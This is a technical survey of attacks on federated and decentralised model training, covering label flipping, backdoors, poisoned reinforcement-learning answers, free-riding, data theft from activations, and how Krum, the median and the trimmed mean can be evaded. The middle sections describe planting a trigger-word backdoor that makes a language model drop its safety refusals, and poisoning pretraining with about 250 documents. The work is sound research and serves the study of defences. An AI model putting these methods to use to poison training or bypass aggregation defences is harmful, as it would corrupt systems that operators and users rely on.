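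### The worst possible model

An attacker who reduces a model's accuracy to 0 per cent, the lowest possible, may leave it more useful than one who reduces it to 50 per cent. Suppose a mailbox receives equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail. If a spam filter is wrong about every email, its user can swap the two labels and have a perfect filter. A filter that guesses at random is right about half the time, and no relabelling will improve it.

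Information theory puts numbers on this. If the two classes are balanced and the filter errs equally often on both, each answer carries

1 + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂ (1 − a)

bits of information about the correct label, where a is the accuracy and 0 · log₂ 0 counts as 0. This comes to 1 bit when a is 1, 0.53 bits when a is 0.9, and nothing when a is 0.5. It then rises again, to 0.53 bits at 0.1 and 1 bit at 0. An attacker who minimises accuracy therefore aims for 0 per cent, while one who wants to destroy the filter's usefulness aims for 50. Below 50 per cent, each further drop hurts users who trust the filter and helps any who have worked out what happened. Working it out is cheap. Twenty emails with known labels are enough, because a coin-tossing filter would get all twenty wrong only about once in a million tries.

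A common attack, static label flipping, would produce such a model if it succeeded completely. As Shejwalkar and colleagues describe it, when there is an even number of classes C, numbered from 0, a participant changes every label y to C − 1 − y. With two classes, this swaps spam and legitimate mail, and with the ten digits, it swaps 0 with 9, 1 with 8 and so on. A model that learned the flipped labels perfectly would score 0 per cent, but anyone who noticed the pattern could recover every correct answer.

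With more than two classes, low accuracy alone doesn't let a user recover the right answers from a model's wrong ones. Suppose a digit classifier never gives the right answer but spreads its answers evenly over the other nine digits. Each answer rules out one digit, and a user who guesses among the rest will be right 11 per cent of the time. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* reports attacked models that scored below 10 per cent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which is slightly worse than chance. Whether they were less useful than random guessing depends on the pattern of their errors, which accuracy doesn't measure. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* takes random guessing as the lowest accuracy to aim for, which seems closer to the right target for an attacker who wants to make the model useless.

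A two-class model with 50 per cent accuracy is not necessarily useless either. The attack on the spam filter left it with parameters (1.01, 0.99), which mark all four emails as spam but still contain what the filter had learned. If the user subtracts the number of counted words from each score, A and B score 0.02 and C and D score −0.02, so every sign is right. This subtraction has the same effect as lowering both parameters by 1, which gives (0.01, −0.01), the filter that was barely confident but always correct.

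A definition of usefulness therefore has to specify which repairs are available. One way to write it is

U(x) = the highest value of A(r(x)) over all repairs r in a set R

where R might include relabelling the answers or an hour of further training. If R contains only the option of doing nothing, U is ordinary accuracy. If it contains training again from scratch with honest participants, no attack on the parameters can lower U. An attacker who wants bad answers as soon as possible should minimise A, and one who wants to destroy the value of the work should minimise U with a fairly generous R. Experiments almost always measure A. That is usually reasonable, because an operator who discovers the damage is more likely to go back to an earlier checkpoint than to decode a broken model.

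### Damage without intent

None of these measures depends on anyone's motives. If a memory error reverses the sign of a participant's gradients, the damage is the same as if the participant had reversed them on purpose.

Degradation is simplest to define by its effect, and an attack by its intent. By these definitions, a broken GPU can degrade a model when nobody is attacking it, and a saboteur has still attacked the model even if the server discards their updates and no harm is done. Intent still matters for predicting what will happen next, because an attacker, unlike a broken GPU, may change tactics when the operator changes the aggregation rule.

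### Losing safety behaviour but not ability

A language model can stop refusing harmful requests without becoming less capable. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) took an existing Llama model of about 1 billion parameters and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on conversations about finance. They split the model into a pipeline of four stages and gave the attacker the second.

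The attacker had privately trained a version of this stage that made the model comply with harmful requests that ended with the word SUDO. During the shared training, the attacker added a tenth of the difference to its own stage every 25 steps. Adding the word to harmful prompts cut the share of safe responses from 80 per cent to 6 per cent, as judged by a second model. Validation loss on the finance data barely changed.

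The trigger word makes this a backdoor. The comparison run had no attacker and is harder to classify. After honest fine-tuning, the model still gave unsafe answers to about 20 per cent of the harmful prompts, and Ersoy and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning itself may be responsible. If so, the model became worse in a way that nobody intended and that the validation loss could not measure.

Whether this is degradation depends on which inputs the evaluator considers ordinary and which answers the evaluator considers correct. A(x) has fallen if the inputs include harmful requests and refusal is the correct answer, but not if the test set consists only of questions about finance. An evaluator of a general assistant should probably include harmful requests, because the public will send them. An attacker who deliberately removes refusals for every user still wants a particular error, so the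 aim is targeted even though the effect is widespread. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related point that the division into targeted and untargeted attacks comes from work on classifiers and does not cover every case of text generation.

### Gibberish after a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied a "denial-of-service" attack, in which the poisoned model writes gibberish when a prompt contains a trigger and otherwise behaves normally. The attack comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the training data. Souly and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text, or only a fixed number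 of documents.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

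To test a model, they had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model.

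Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model's scores on standard tests of ability did not fall substantially. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor.

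Despite its name, this kind of attack isn't untargeted degradation. If a share q of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, and the trigger adds Δ to the loss on each of them, the average loss rises by q · Δ. For a string that almost nobody types, q is close to zero, so the average loss barely changes however bad the gibberish is. If the attacker could use a word as common as "the" as the trigger, the same behaviour would ruin the model for nearly everyone, and the attack would be a backdoor only in a technical sense.

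*Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term differently, to mean poisoning that makes a model keep generating text until it reaches the length limit. Adding one poisoned example to the fine-tuning data of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for less than a dollar, lengthened outputs from about 500 tokens to 16,000. Sponge poisoning causes the same kind of harm.

Souly and colleagues studied only centrally trained models. One team controlled each run, with no separate participants or aggregation rule, and the simulated attacker could change only the training data. Their figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't show how many an attacker would need if they reached only one participant among many, whose update the server then averaged with honest ones.

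## Aims other than general degradation

Only some dishonest participants want to lower the global model's accuracy. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants other people to use the model, so it has to perform well on its normal task. Someone who joins a run to get a model without working for it also wants training to succeed.

| Aim | What the attacker tries to increase | What the attacker needs from the global model |
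|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Errors on ordinary inputs | Low accuracy |
| Targeted error or backdoor | Chosen answers to chosen inputs | Normal accuracy on everything else |
| Free-riding | Value of the finished model, minus the cost of taking part | High accuracy |
| Payment for false work | Payment, minus the cost of taking part | Enough accuracy for the payments to continue |
| Advantage over other participants | Gap between a private model and the global one | Lower accuracy than the private model has |
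| Reading other participants' data | Knowledge of the data | Undisturbed training |

### Chosen errors in a model that otherwise works

Let S(x) be the share of the attacker's chosen inputs to which a model with parameters x gives the answer the attacker wants. As before, A(x) is its accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attacker who wants a targeted error or a backdoor solves

maximise S(x*(m)) subject to A(x*(m)) ≥ A₀ − τ

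where A₀ is the accuracy that an honest run would have reached and τ is the largest drop that the operator would overlook. An attacker who wants general degradation minimises A(x*(m)) instead. If a backdoored model breaks the accuracy condition, the operator may throw it away, and then the backdoor never affects anyone.

The condition is easy to meet if the chosen inputs are rare. One wrong answer in a test set of 10,000 images lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

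Two groups brought this kind of attack to federated learning in 2018. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues studied targeted errors. Ten participants, one of them malicious, trained a classifier on small pictures of clothes and shoes. The attacker wanted the global model to classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. It trained its own copy of the model towards that answer and multiplied the resulting update by ten, so that averaging with nine honest updates would not dilute it. After three rounds the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still reached good accuracy on other pictures. When the attacker instead added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture to its training data and sent the resulting update without multiplying it, the global model's classification of the sandal did not change.

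An update multiplied by ten is conspicuous. A server could apply each update on its own and test the resulting model, or measure how far the update lies from the others, and either check would have exposed this attacker. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a second objective, which was to minimise

λ · (loss on the sandal labelled "sneaker") + (loss on honest data) + ρ · (distance from last round's average honest update)

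where λ and ρ set how much weight the first and last terms get. The middle term makes the attacker do the same training as everyone else. With this objective, the update passed the accuracy test in 10 of 15 rounds, when the server tolerated a drop of ten percentage points. A version that worked on the sandal and on the other two terms alternately passed in almost every round.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, studied backdoors whose triggers occur naturally. They made an image classifier label green cars as birds, and made a phone keyboard's word predictor finish certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. Somebody who photographs a green car sets off the first backdoor without knowing it exists. The attacker doesn't have to alter the photograph, as they would in an evasion attack.

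In the image experiment, the server picked 10 of 100 participants each round. One malicious participant, picked once, raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. In this method, called model replacement, the attacker trains a complete substitute for the global model and scales up the difference between the substitute and the current model so that it survives averaging. The server then ends up with roughly the substitute. The method works best late in training, so the attacker benefits from the honest participants' success, because their updates largely cancel out as the model approaches convergence.

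Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained a word predictor on the posts of about 83,000 Reddit users, treating each user as a participant. An attacker who controlled about eight users (0.01 per cent) achieved an average success rate of 50 per cent over 100 rounds. Secure aggregation would help such an attacker, because it prevents the server from seeing the enlarged update.

### Why honest training may not remove a backdoor

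In the spam filter example, the attacker's false update made the filter block legitimate mail, but about fifteen rounds of honest updates repaired the filter. A backdoor in the same filter could last much longer. Suppose again that the filter has a third parameter, for a nonsense word that appears in no honest email, and that an attacker has driven it to −100. The gradient on an email is (p − y) · z, and the third entry of z is 0 in every honest email, so the third entry of every honest gradient is 0. The parameter therefore stays at −100 however long the honest participants continue training.

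Neural networks do not separate inputs this neatly, so honest updates usually disturb a backdoor somewhat. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors triggered by common phrases faded sooner than those triggered by unusual ones, probably because honest participants' text contained the common phrases and training on it overwrote the planted answers. In their word predictor, 94 per cent of the parameters were tied to particular words, and of these, each participant changed only the ones for words in their own posts. Even a rather poor backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds after a single malicious update.

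The two groups disagreed about whose attack was more practical. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that replacing the whole model does not work before it has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues later objected that Bhagoji's attacker would have to take part in every round because later training would otherwise erase the error. Both objections are plausible, and together they suggest that an attacker who can take part only once would do better late in the run, although in a large federated system the server decides when each participant takes part.

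### A backdoor planted from one pipeline stage

Ersoy and colleagues used one pipeline stage to plant a backdoor that made a Llama model comply with harmful requests ending in a trigger word. The attacker controlled a middle stage and could see neither the prompts nor the finished answers.

An operator worried about such an attack might train the finished model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. Ersoy and colleagues tried this, using examples of harmful requests paired with safe answers. When the attacker had added the backdoor gradually, the model still complied with more than 60 per cent of harmful requests containing the trigger, down from 94 per cent before the safety training. The same safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker had made the whole change to its stage at the start of the shared training.

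The experiment used one model of about 1 billion parameters and one type of fine-tuning data, so the 60 per cent figure may not apply to other runs. The attacker also had to know the original model and exactly which layers its stage contained. Knowing the original model is realistic when participants fine-tune a published one. According to Ersoy and colleagues, an attacker who didn't know the layers could prepare a separate change for each possible stage, with extra work. Training from scratch would be harder to attack this way because there would be no published model from which to prepare the change.

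Ersoy and colleagues contrast their backdoor with an earlier attack in which a pipeline participant reversed the signs of activations and sent noise back as gradients. An operator could detect the earlier attack by watching the loss, though not necessarily identify the culprit. The backdoor barely changed the loss.

### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers, by making those that earn a high reward more likely. In GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and a program scores them. For a mathematics problem, an answer might earn 1 if it has the right format and the right result, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then computes

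advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a group has four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training makes every token of the first two answers more likely and every token of the last two less likely.

In the decentralised version, participants share the answers as text, and each uses them to update its own copy of the model. Because participants do not average updates, the weak point is the scoring, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct answer also contains an irrelevant sentence, training rewards that sentence as much as the arithmetic.

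In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen tested what a malicious participant could do by sharing poisoned answers. These had to earn the same reward as good ones. Merely sharing wrong answers would achieve little, because a wrong answer alongside correct ones gets a negative advantage and the model learns to avoid it. The reward therefore gives some protection against crude degradation, but not against additions to correct answers.

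In most experiments, three honest participants and one malicious one trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on school mathematics or programming. Blagoev and colleagues ran each experiment five times, for 100 rounds, and measured how often the honest participants' models reproduced the planted behaviour. They also tested two defences. In the first, honest participants rejected any answer containing a token outside the 50 that their own copy of the model ranked most likely at that point. In the second, another language model judged whether each answer was correct and free of malicious content.

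| What the attacker planted | Success without a defence | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Nearly 100 per cent within 40 rounds | Prevented it | Prevented it |
| The false step that 2 and 2 make 5, in an answer with the right result | About 90 per cent | Failed | Succeeded only until about round 50, after which the models unlearned it |
| Use of a code library that the attacker might own | Over 50 per cent | Prevented it | Prevented it |

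The token check probably missed the false sum because "5" is not a very unlikely continuation of "2 + 2 =". The judge was more reliable, but it had 14 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the models in training, and it rejected 25 per cent of a set of good honest solutions.

One malicious participant in four is a large share. At very low shares, the attack failed when all participants answered the same prompts, because each group contained too few poisoned answers. The attack remained almost as effective when each participant answered its own prompts, because the attacker then wrote every answer in its groups.

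### Taking the model or the payment without the work

A free-rider wants the benefits of taking part without doing its share of the work. It tries to maximise V − c, where V is the value of what it receives and c is the value of the resources it uses. When the benefit is the finished model, V rises with the model's accuracy, so a free-rider has a reason to want the other participants to succeed.

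*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) classifies poisoning attacks as malicious and free-riding as exploitative, meaning that the attacker seeks personal gain without doing direct harm. It also classifies free-riding as untargeted, which is true in that a free-rider does not aim to cause a particular error. However, a free-rider does not aim to degrade the model either.

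The harm from free-riding depends on what the free-rider sends. In the toy model with the loss (x − 3)², four honest participants bring the loss below 0.01 in 14 rounds. If one of them instead sends 0 every round, the average gradient is a quarter too small and the run takes 19 rounds. A free-rider could also send 0 in the first round and then send back the previous round's average, which it can work out from two successive global models. The run then takes 13 rounds, one fewer than with four honest participants, because repeating the previous step gives the parameter momentum, which happens to help here.

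The toy model leaves out the main harm, which is that the shared model gains nothing from the free-rider's data or computing power. A hospital that holds the only records of a rare disease could make the global model much worse at diagnosing it by not training on those records. The hospital's update would look unremarkable, because it would closely resemble what the server had computed one round earlier.

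In networks that pay participants, free-riding can become fraud. Suppose honest work earns a payment P and costs c. A fake update costs nothing, but the operator detects it with probability s, withholds the payment and keeps a deposit D. Faking then earns (1 − s)P − sD on average and honest work earns P − c, so faking pays better whenever

c > s · (P + D)

If a task pays 10 and costs 8 to do honestly, and there is no deposit, the operator has to detect more than 80 per cent of fakes to make honest work the better choice. A deposit of 90, lost when a fake is detected, reduces this to 8 per cent. Deposits deter participants who want money, but they only make the attack more expensive for someone who wants to ruin the model and is willing to lose the deposit.

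Another reason measures against free-riding may not stop sabotage is that an attacker can do the required work and still poison its answers. In decentralised GRPO, an operator could keep the correct answers secret so that participants can't collect rewards by copying them. Blagoev and colleagues tested this with an attacker that solved each problem several times and took the most common result as correct. Its attacks worked about as well as when the answers weren't secret.

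### Spoiling the global model for a private advantage

An attacker who degrades the global model normally ends up with a bad model too. Zhang and Ye (2025), in *FedThief*, consider participants who are also competitors, such as lenders that jointly train a model to predict which loans will fail. The attackers send false updates but also train a private model that they keep to themselves. They want to maximise

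A(private model) − A(global model)

The attackers pool their honest gradients to train the private model, then combine its predictions with those of two other models, one that follows the global model and one that imitates the damage. Because the attackers know roughly how they have distorted the global model, they can still extract useful information from it.

Zhang and Ye tested this with 50 participants who held equal shares of an image dataset. On CIFAR-10, with plain averaging and 20 attackers using the method from *A Little Is Enough*, the global model's accuracy fell from 61.3 to 41.4 per cent. The attackers' own model scored 52.2 per cent, which was 10.8 points better than the honest participants got but 9.0 points worse than if everybody had been honest.

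The attack therefore makes sense only for attackers who care enough about being ahead. They lose 9.0 points and the others lose 19.9, so if they value each point the others lose at w points of their own, the attack is worthwhile when w is greater than about 0.46. A hospital that just wants accurate diagnoses would do better to cooperate, but a trading firm whose profits depend on predicting better than its rivals might do better to attack.

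The gains were also much smaller in easier settings. With plain averaging on MNIST, the attackers were never more than half a percentage point ahead, and under some robust aggregation rules they were slightly behind. Much of their success on CIFAR-10 came from together holding two-fifths of the participants' data. In a separate test with another attack, the private model scored 50.2 per cent alone and 56.0 per cent when combined with the other two. A single attacker would have far less data. All the experiments also assumed that participants' data were alike.

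### Reading other participants' data

An attacker who wants the training data has the most to lose from disrupting training. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) studies a pipeline in which one participant follows the protocol exactly but records what it receives. Security researchers call such a participant honest but curious. It sends the same messages m as an honest participant would, so x*(m) is the same as in a run without an attacker.

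A participant receives activations, which are long lists of numbers, from the previous stage of the pipeline. Because these depend on the text that entered the pipeline, an attacker can learn to recover the text from them. In an activation inversion attack, the attacker runs public text through the first layers of the published model, records the activations and trains a second model to turn them back into text. It then applies this second model to the activations from the shared training.

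This works because fine-tuning changes the activations only moderately. Dai and colleagues compared activations for the same text before and after fine-tuning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was close to 1 in the early layers and above 0.5 in the later ones. They then split each of three models, of about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, into six stages and gave the attacker the third. In the smallest model, GPT2-XL, the attacker recovered 62 per cent of private email addresses exactly. Across all models and four datasets, the attacker's reconstructions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on a standard measure of word overlap.

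Like the pipeline backdoor, the attack needs a published model as its starting point. It also needs private text worth stealing, which a run on public web pages mostly lacks. The attack is probably more dangerous than degradation for a company that fine-tunes a model on customer records using strangers' machines, because neither checking the model's accuracy nor repeating the participants' computations would reveal the theft.

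### Whether a defence can ignore the attacker's aim

There is a good argument that a defence should ignore aims altogether. A Byzantine participant may send anything, so a proof about Byzantine participants contains no assumption about what they want. Let ḡ be the average of the honest updates and R(g₁, …, gₙ) the result of a robust aggregation rule. A guarantee might have the form

‖R(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖ ≤ b, whatever the Byzantine participants send

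If this holds for every possible false update, it holds whether the update comes from a saboteur, a broken GPU or someone planting a backdoor. The operator does not have to guess anyone's motives, and an attacker gains nothing by changing plans halfway through.

If b is 0, the aggregate is exactly the honest average and false updates have no effect, so the argument succeeds for every aim that requires changing the model. Checking by recomputation can come close to this. For example, Blagoev and colleagues point out, though they did not build such a system, that participants in decentralised GRPO could check each other's answers perfectly if they held identical models, used arithmetic that gives the same bits on every machine and published their random seeds.

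If b is greater than 0, attackers can use the remaining freedom in different ways. Suppose a model has a million parameters and computes a score by multiplying each by an input value of 1 or −1 and adding the results. An attacker shifts every parameter by 0.0001, up or down. On an ordinary input, whose signs are unrelated to the attacker's choices, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.1. On an input whose signs match those of the shifts, the changes all add up and the score moves by 100. The distance between the honest and altered parameters is 0.1 in both cases. A limit that makes the shift harmless on average can therefore leave it very harmful on an input the attacker has chosen.

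Guarantees about the average loss also fail to rule out backdoors with rare triggers, because these barely change the average. For example, a theorem might guarantee that no attack can add more than 0.01 to the average loss. A backdoor could still add 1,000 to the loss on one input in a million, because that raises the average by only 0.001.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested two robust aggregation rules against targeted errors, with one attacker among ten participants. Krum, which keeps the single update closest to its neighbours, selected the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The global model learned the attacker's chosen error and was otherwise accurate. When the server instead took the median of each parameter's updates, the model gave the wrong answer with a confidence of nearly 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. Bhagoji and colleagues argue that the attacks succeeded because the designers of these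 rules had tried to prevent convergence to a bad model rather than targeted errors.

That explanation is probably incomplete. The proofs behind both rules place conditions on the loss that neural networks generally don't meet, as Bhagoji and colleagues note. They also found that a cruder version of their attack could make Krum converge to a model with poor accuracy, which Krum is supposed to prevent. Krum may therefore have been weak in this setting regardless of the attacker's aim.

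Bagdasaryan and colleagues likewise conclude that Byzantine-tolerant rules ensure "convergence (but not integrity)". In their experiments, Krum made the backdoor attack stronger. Krum selects a single update at each step, so when it selects the attacker's, no honest updates dilute it.

False updates that stay close to the honest average can also serve general degradation. *A Little Is Enough* describes an attack in which malicious participants shift their updates by about as much as honest updates ordinarily differ from one another, so robust rules have no clear outlier to discard. A single shift does little, but shifts in a consistent direction can accumulate over many rounds, while honest errors tend to cancel out. When Zhang and Ye used the attack with 10 malicious participants among 50, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.3 to 46.7 per cent under the trimmed mean. An operator therefore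 can't assume that an update close to the others is harmless, or that its harm is limited to a few chosen inputs.

According to *Partner in Crime* (2024), most untargeted poisoning attacks are unsuitable for producing targeted errors because targeted attacks have different objectives and strategies. For example, a huge random update may ruin a model, but it won't train the model to classify a particular sandal as a sneaker.

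Worst-case guarantees about aggregation suit untargeted degradation, where the attacker wants to raise the average loss. A proven limit on that rise also limits the attacker's success, provided that the run meets the proof's assumptions. The guarantees fit free-riding much less well, because a free-rider's main offence is failing to contribute honest work. They are irrelevant to a participant who only reads data, since that participant sends nothing false.

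## How a few false updates degrade a model when a server combines them

Plain averaging has no worst-case guarantee, and neither does any other rule that multiplies the updates by fixed weights and adds them up. Such a linear rule computes

R = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ

where R is the aggregate, gᵢ is participant i's update and none of the weights λᵢ is zero. In the plain average, every weight is 1/n. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine participant can make R equal to any target U.

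Let participant n be the Byzantine one, and let S = λ₁g₁ + … + λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁ be the honest part of the sum. If the attacker sends gₙ = (U − S)/λₙ, the aggregate is S + λₙ · (U − S)/λₙ = U.

Suppose three honest participants send gradients of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and the attacker wants an average of −1. The honest gradients add up to 3.0, so the attacker sends 4 · (−1) − 3.0 = −7, and the average of all four is −1. Without the attacker, the average would be 1.0, so the server takes a step of the same length but in the opposite direction.

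The attacker needs to know S, the sum of the honest gradients, to hit the target exactly, but a rough guess is enough to do harm. If it guesses that S is 2.7, it sends −6.7 and the average is −0.925. Adding honest participants doesn't prevent the attack. With 999 of them averaging 1, the attacker has to send −1,999, which is easier to notice but just as effective if nobody checks. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could cancel the attack by setting the attacker's weight to zero, but it would first have to know which participant was the attacker.

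A cap on the size of updates makes the rule non-linear, so the lemma no longer applies. With a cap of 1.5, the attacker in the example can send at most −1.5, and the average is 0.375, which is too small but has the right sign. Later in training, when the honest gradients average only 0.1, the same capped update makes the average −0.3, which has the wrong sign. More sophisticated rules have the same problem, because honest gradients shrink as training succeeds.

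### What a resilient rule has to achieve

Whether a step helps depends on its inner product with the true gradient g. The inner product of two lists of numbers, written ⟨a, b⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For a small learning rate γ, a step along R changes the average loss F as follows:

F(x − γR) ≈ F(x) − γ · ⟨g, R⟩

The loss goes down if ⟨g, R⟩ is positive and up if it is negative. Blanchard and colleagues build their definition of resilience on this. Suppose each honest update is an independent random estimate of g that is right on average. A rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α below 90 degrees, if it meets two conditions whatever the f Byzantine participants send:

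1. ⟨E[R], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0, where E[R] is the average of R over the random samples of data.
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, the average of ‖R‖ʳ stays below a bound built from the corresponding averages for honest updates.

The first condition ensures that the aggregate points downhill on average. It holds if E[R] is close enough to g. For instance, if the true gradient is 1 and E[R] is within 0.4 of it, the inner product is at least 0.6. The average of −1 in the example gives an inner product of −1, so it fails the condition. The second condition excludes rules that are right on average but occasionally produce an enormous step.

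### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Blanchard and colleagues designed a rule called Krum to meet these conditions. The server has to assume a value for f, and then works as follows.

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others. The total is that update's score.
3. It takes the update with the lowest score as the aggregate and discards the rest.

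Krum needs at least five participants to tolerate one Byzantine participant, so suppose a fourth honest participant with a gradient of 1.1 joins the earlier example. Each score now covers 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 neighbours.

| Update | Two nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.8 (or 1.2) | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.02 |
| −7 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 124.84 |

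Krum selects 1.1. The plain average would be −0.58.

Two other common rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, which is 1.0 here. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. It gives 0.97, slightly less than the honest average of 1.025, because it drops the honest 1.2 along with the −7. So even when the server trims every false value, an attacker can still bias the result by causing the server to discard as many honest values at the other end.

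Krum may select a false update, so the proof has to show that any false update it selects is harmless. Krum scores each update by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which leaves out f + 1 of the n − 1 other updates. At most f of those left out are Byzantine, so for any honest update, at least one other honest update is farther away than every neighbour. This limits how much a false neighbour can add to an honest update's score. Krum selects a false update only if its score is no higher than that of any honest update, so the false update must also be fairly close to the honest ones.

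"Fairly close" depends on the noise. Let s be the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient. The guarantee for Krum holds only if

η · s < ‖g‖, where η² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2))

With 25 participants, η is about 7 if one is Byzantine and about 59 if 11 are, which is the most Krum allows. With 11, the honest error must be less than a fifty-ninth of the gradient. Participants can reduce their error by using more examples per update, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. If the error starts out as large as the gradient, each participant needs about 3,400 times as many examples.

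Blanchard and colleagues prove that, under further conditions on the loss, training with Krum reaches a region where the gradient is no larger than η · s, which they call almost flat. Such a region can still contain bad models, and Byzantine participants can exploit the noise inside it.

Krum has another weakness when a model has many parameters. According to Baruch and colleagues, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault pointed out that a large change to one parameter may hardly affect the distance between two updates. Suppose a model has a million parameters and each honest update differs from the honest average by about 0.01 in each parameter. Two honest updates are then about 14 apart. A false update that matches the honest average except for a shift of 9 in one parameter is only about 13.5 from each honest update, so Krum would select it over the honest ones, even though the shift is 900 times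 the ordinary variation.

El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy, Bulyan, uses Krum repeatedly to pick a set of plausible updates, then takes a trimmed mean of each parameter within the set. Of n participants, it tolerates at most (n − 3)/4 Byzantine ones, or 5 out of 25.

### When the aggregate points the wrong way

A robust rule can keep the aggregate close to the honest updates and still move the model in a direction that increases its loss. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example with five participants. The three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.1, and the two false ones are −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest average.

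As intended, the median is a value that an honest participant sent, and it is only 0.2 from the honest average, but it has the wrong sign. Its inner product with the honest average is 0.1 · (−0.1) = −0.01, so the step slightly increases the loss. The false values can be extreme as long as they are on one side, because their distance from the median doesn't affect it.

Xie and colleagues prove a general version for the case in which honest participants outnumber attackers by one. If all the false values lie below the honest ones, the median is the smallest honest value. Suppose the honest values for each parameter have a standard deviation of at least σ. The smallest of n − f honest values is then, on average, at least σ/√(n − f − 1) below the true gradient. The attack can therefore make the inner product negative whenever every entry of the true gradient is smaller in size than

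σ / √(n − f − 1)

With 13 honest participants and 12 attackers, the threshold is about 0.29σ. It holds for any distribution of the noise and often underestimates the attack. If the noise follows a bell curve, the smallest of 13 values is on average about 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack also works against much larger gradients.

The condition gets easier to meet as training goes on, so the median is most vulnerable near the end. The true gradient approaches zero near a good model, but the noise remains because the participants still draw different samples.

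Krum fails in a different way, by selecting an attacker's value. In the second example from Xie and colleagues, six honest participants send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then selects the value with the lowest score. Each attacker scores 0.0244, because two of its neighbours are identical copies at distance zero, while the best honest score is 0.0304. Krum therefore selects −0.1, although the honest average is about 0.22 and three attackers among nine participants is within Krum's limit.

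Xie and colleagues tested both attacks by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants. Twelve of the participants were attackers in the test against the median, and 11 were attackers in the test against Krum. The attackers knew all the honest gradients and sent the average of those gradients multiplied by −ε.

| Rule | Training failed or stalled | The rule withstood the attack |
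|---|---|---|
| Median | ε of 10, 0.1 and 0 | ε of −10, where false gradients were large but pointed the right way |
| Krum | ε of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | ε of 10 |

Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against reversed gradients, but they had scaled the gradients up, which made them easy to reject. Earlier tests of the median had used flipped labels. Xie and colleagues suggest that flipped labels probably produce false values on both sides of the honest ones, so the false values largely cancel out.

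At ε = 0, the attackers sent zeros, and training with the median made no progress. In Blanchard and colleagues' protocol, the server treats a missing update as zero. If it used the median, 12 of 25 participants could presumably stall a run by sending nothing.

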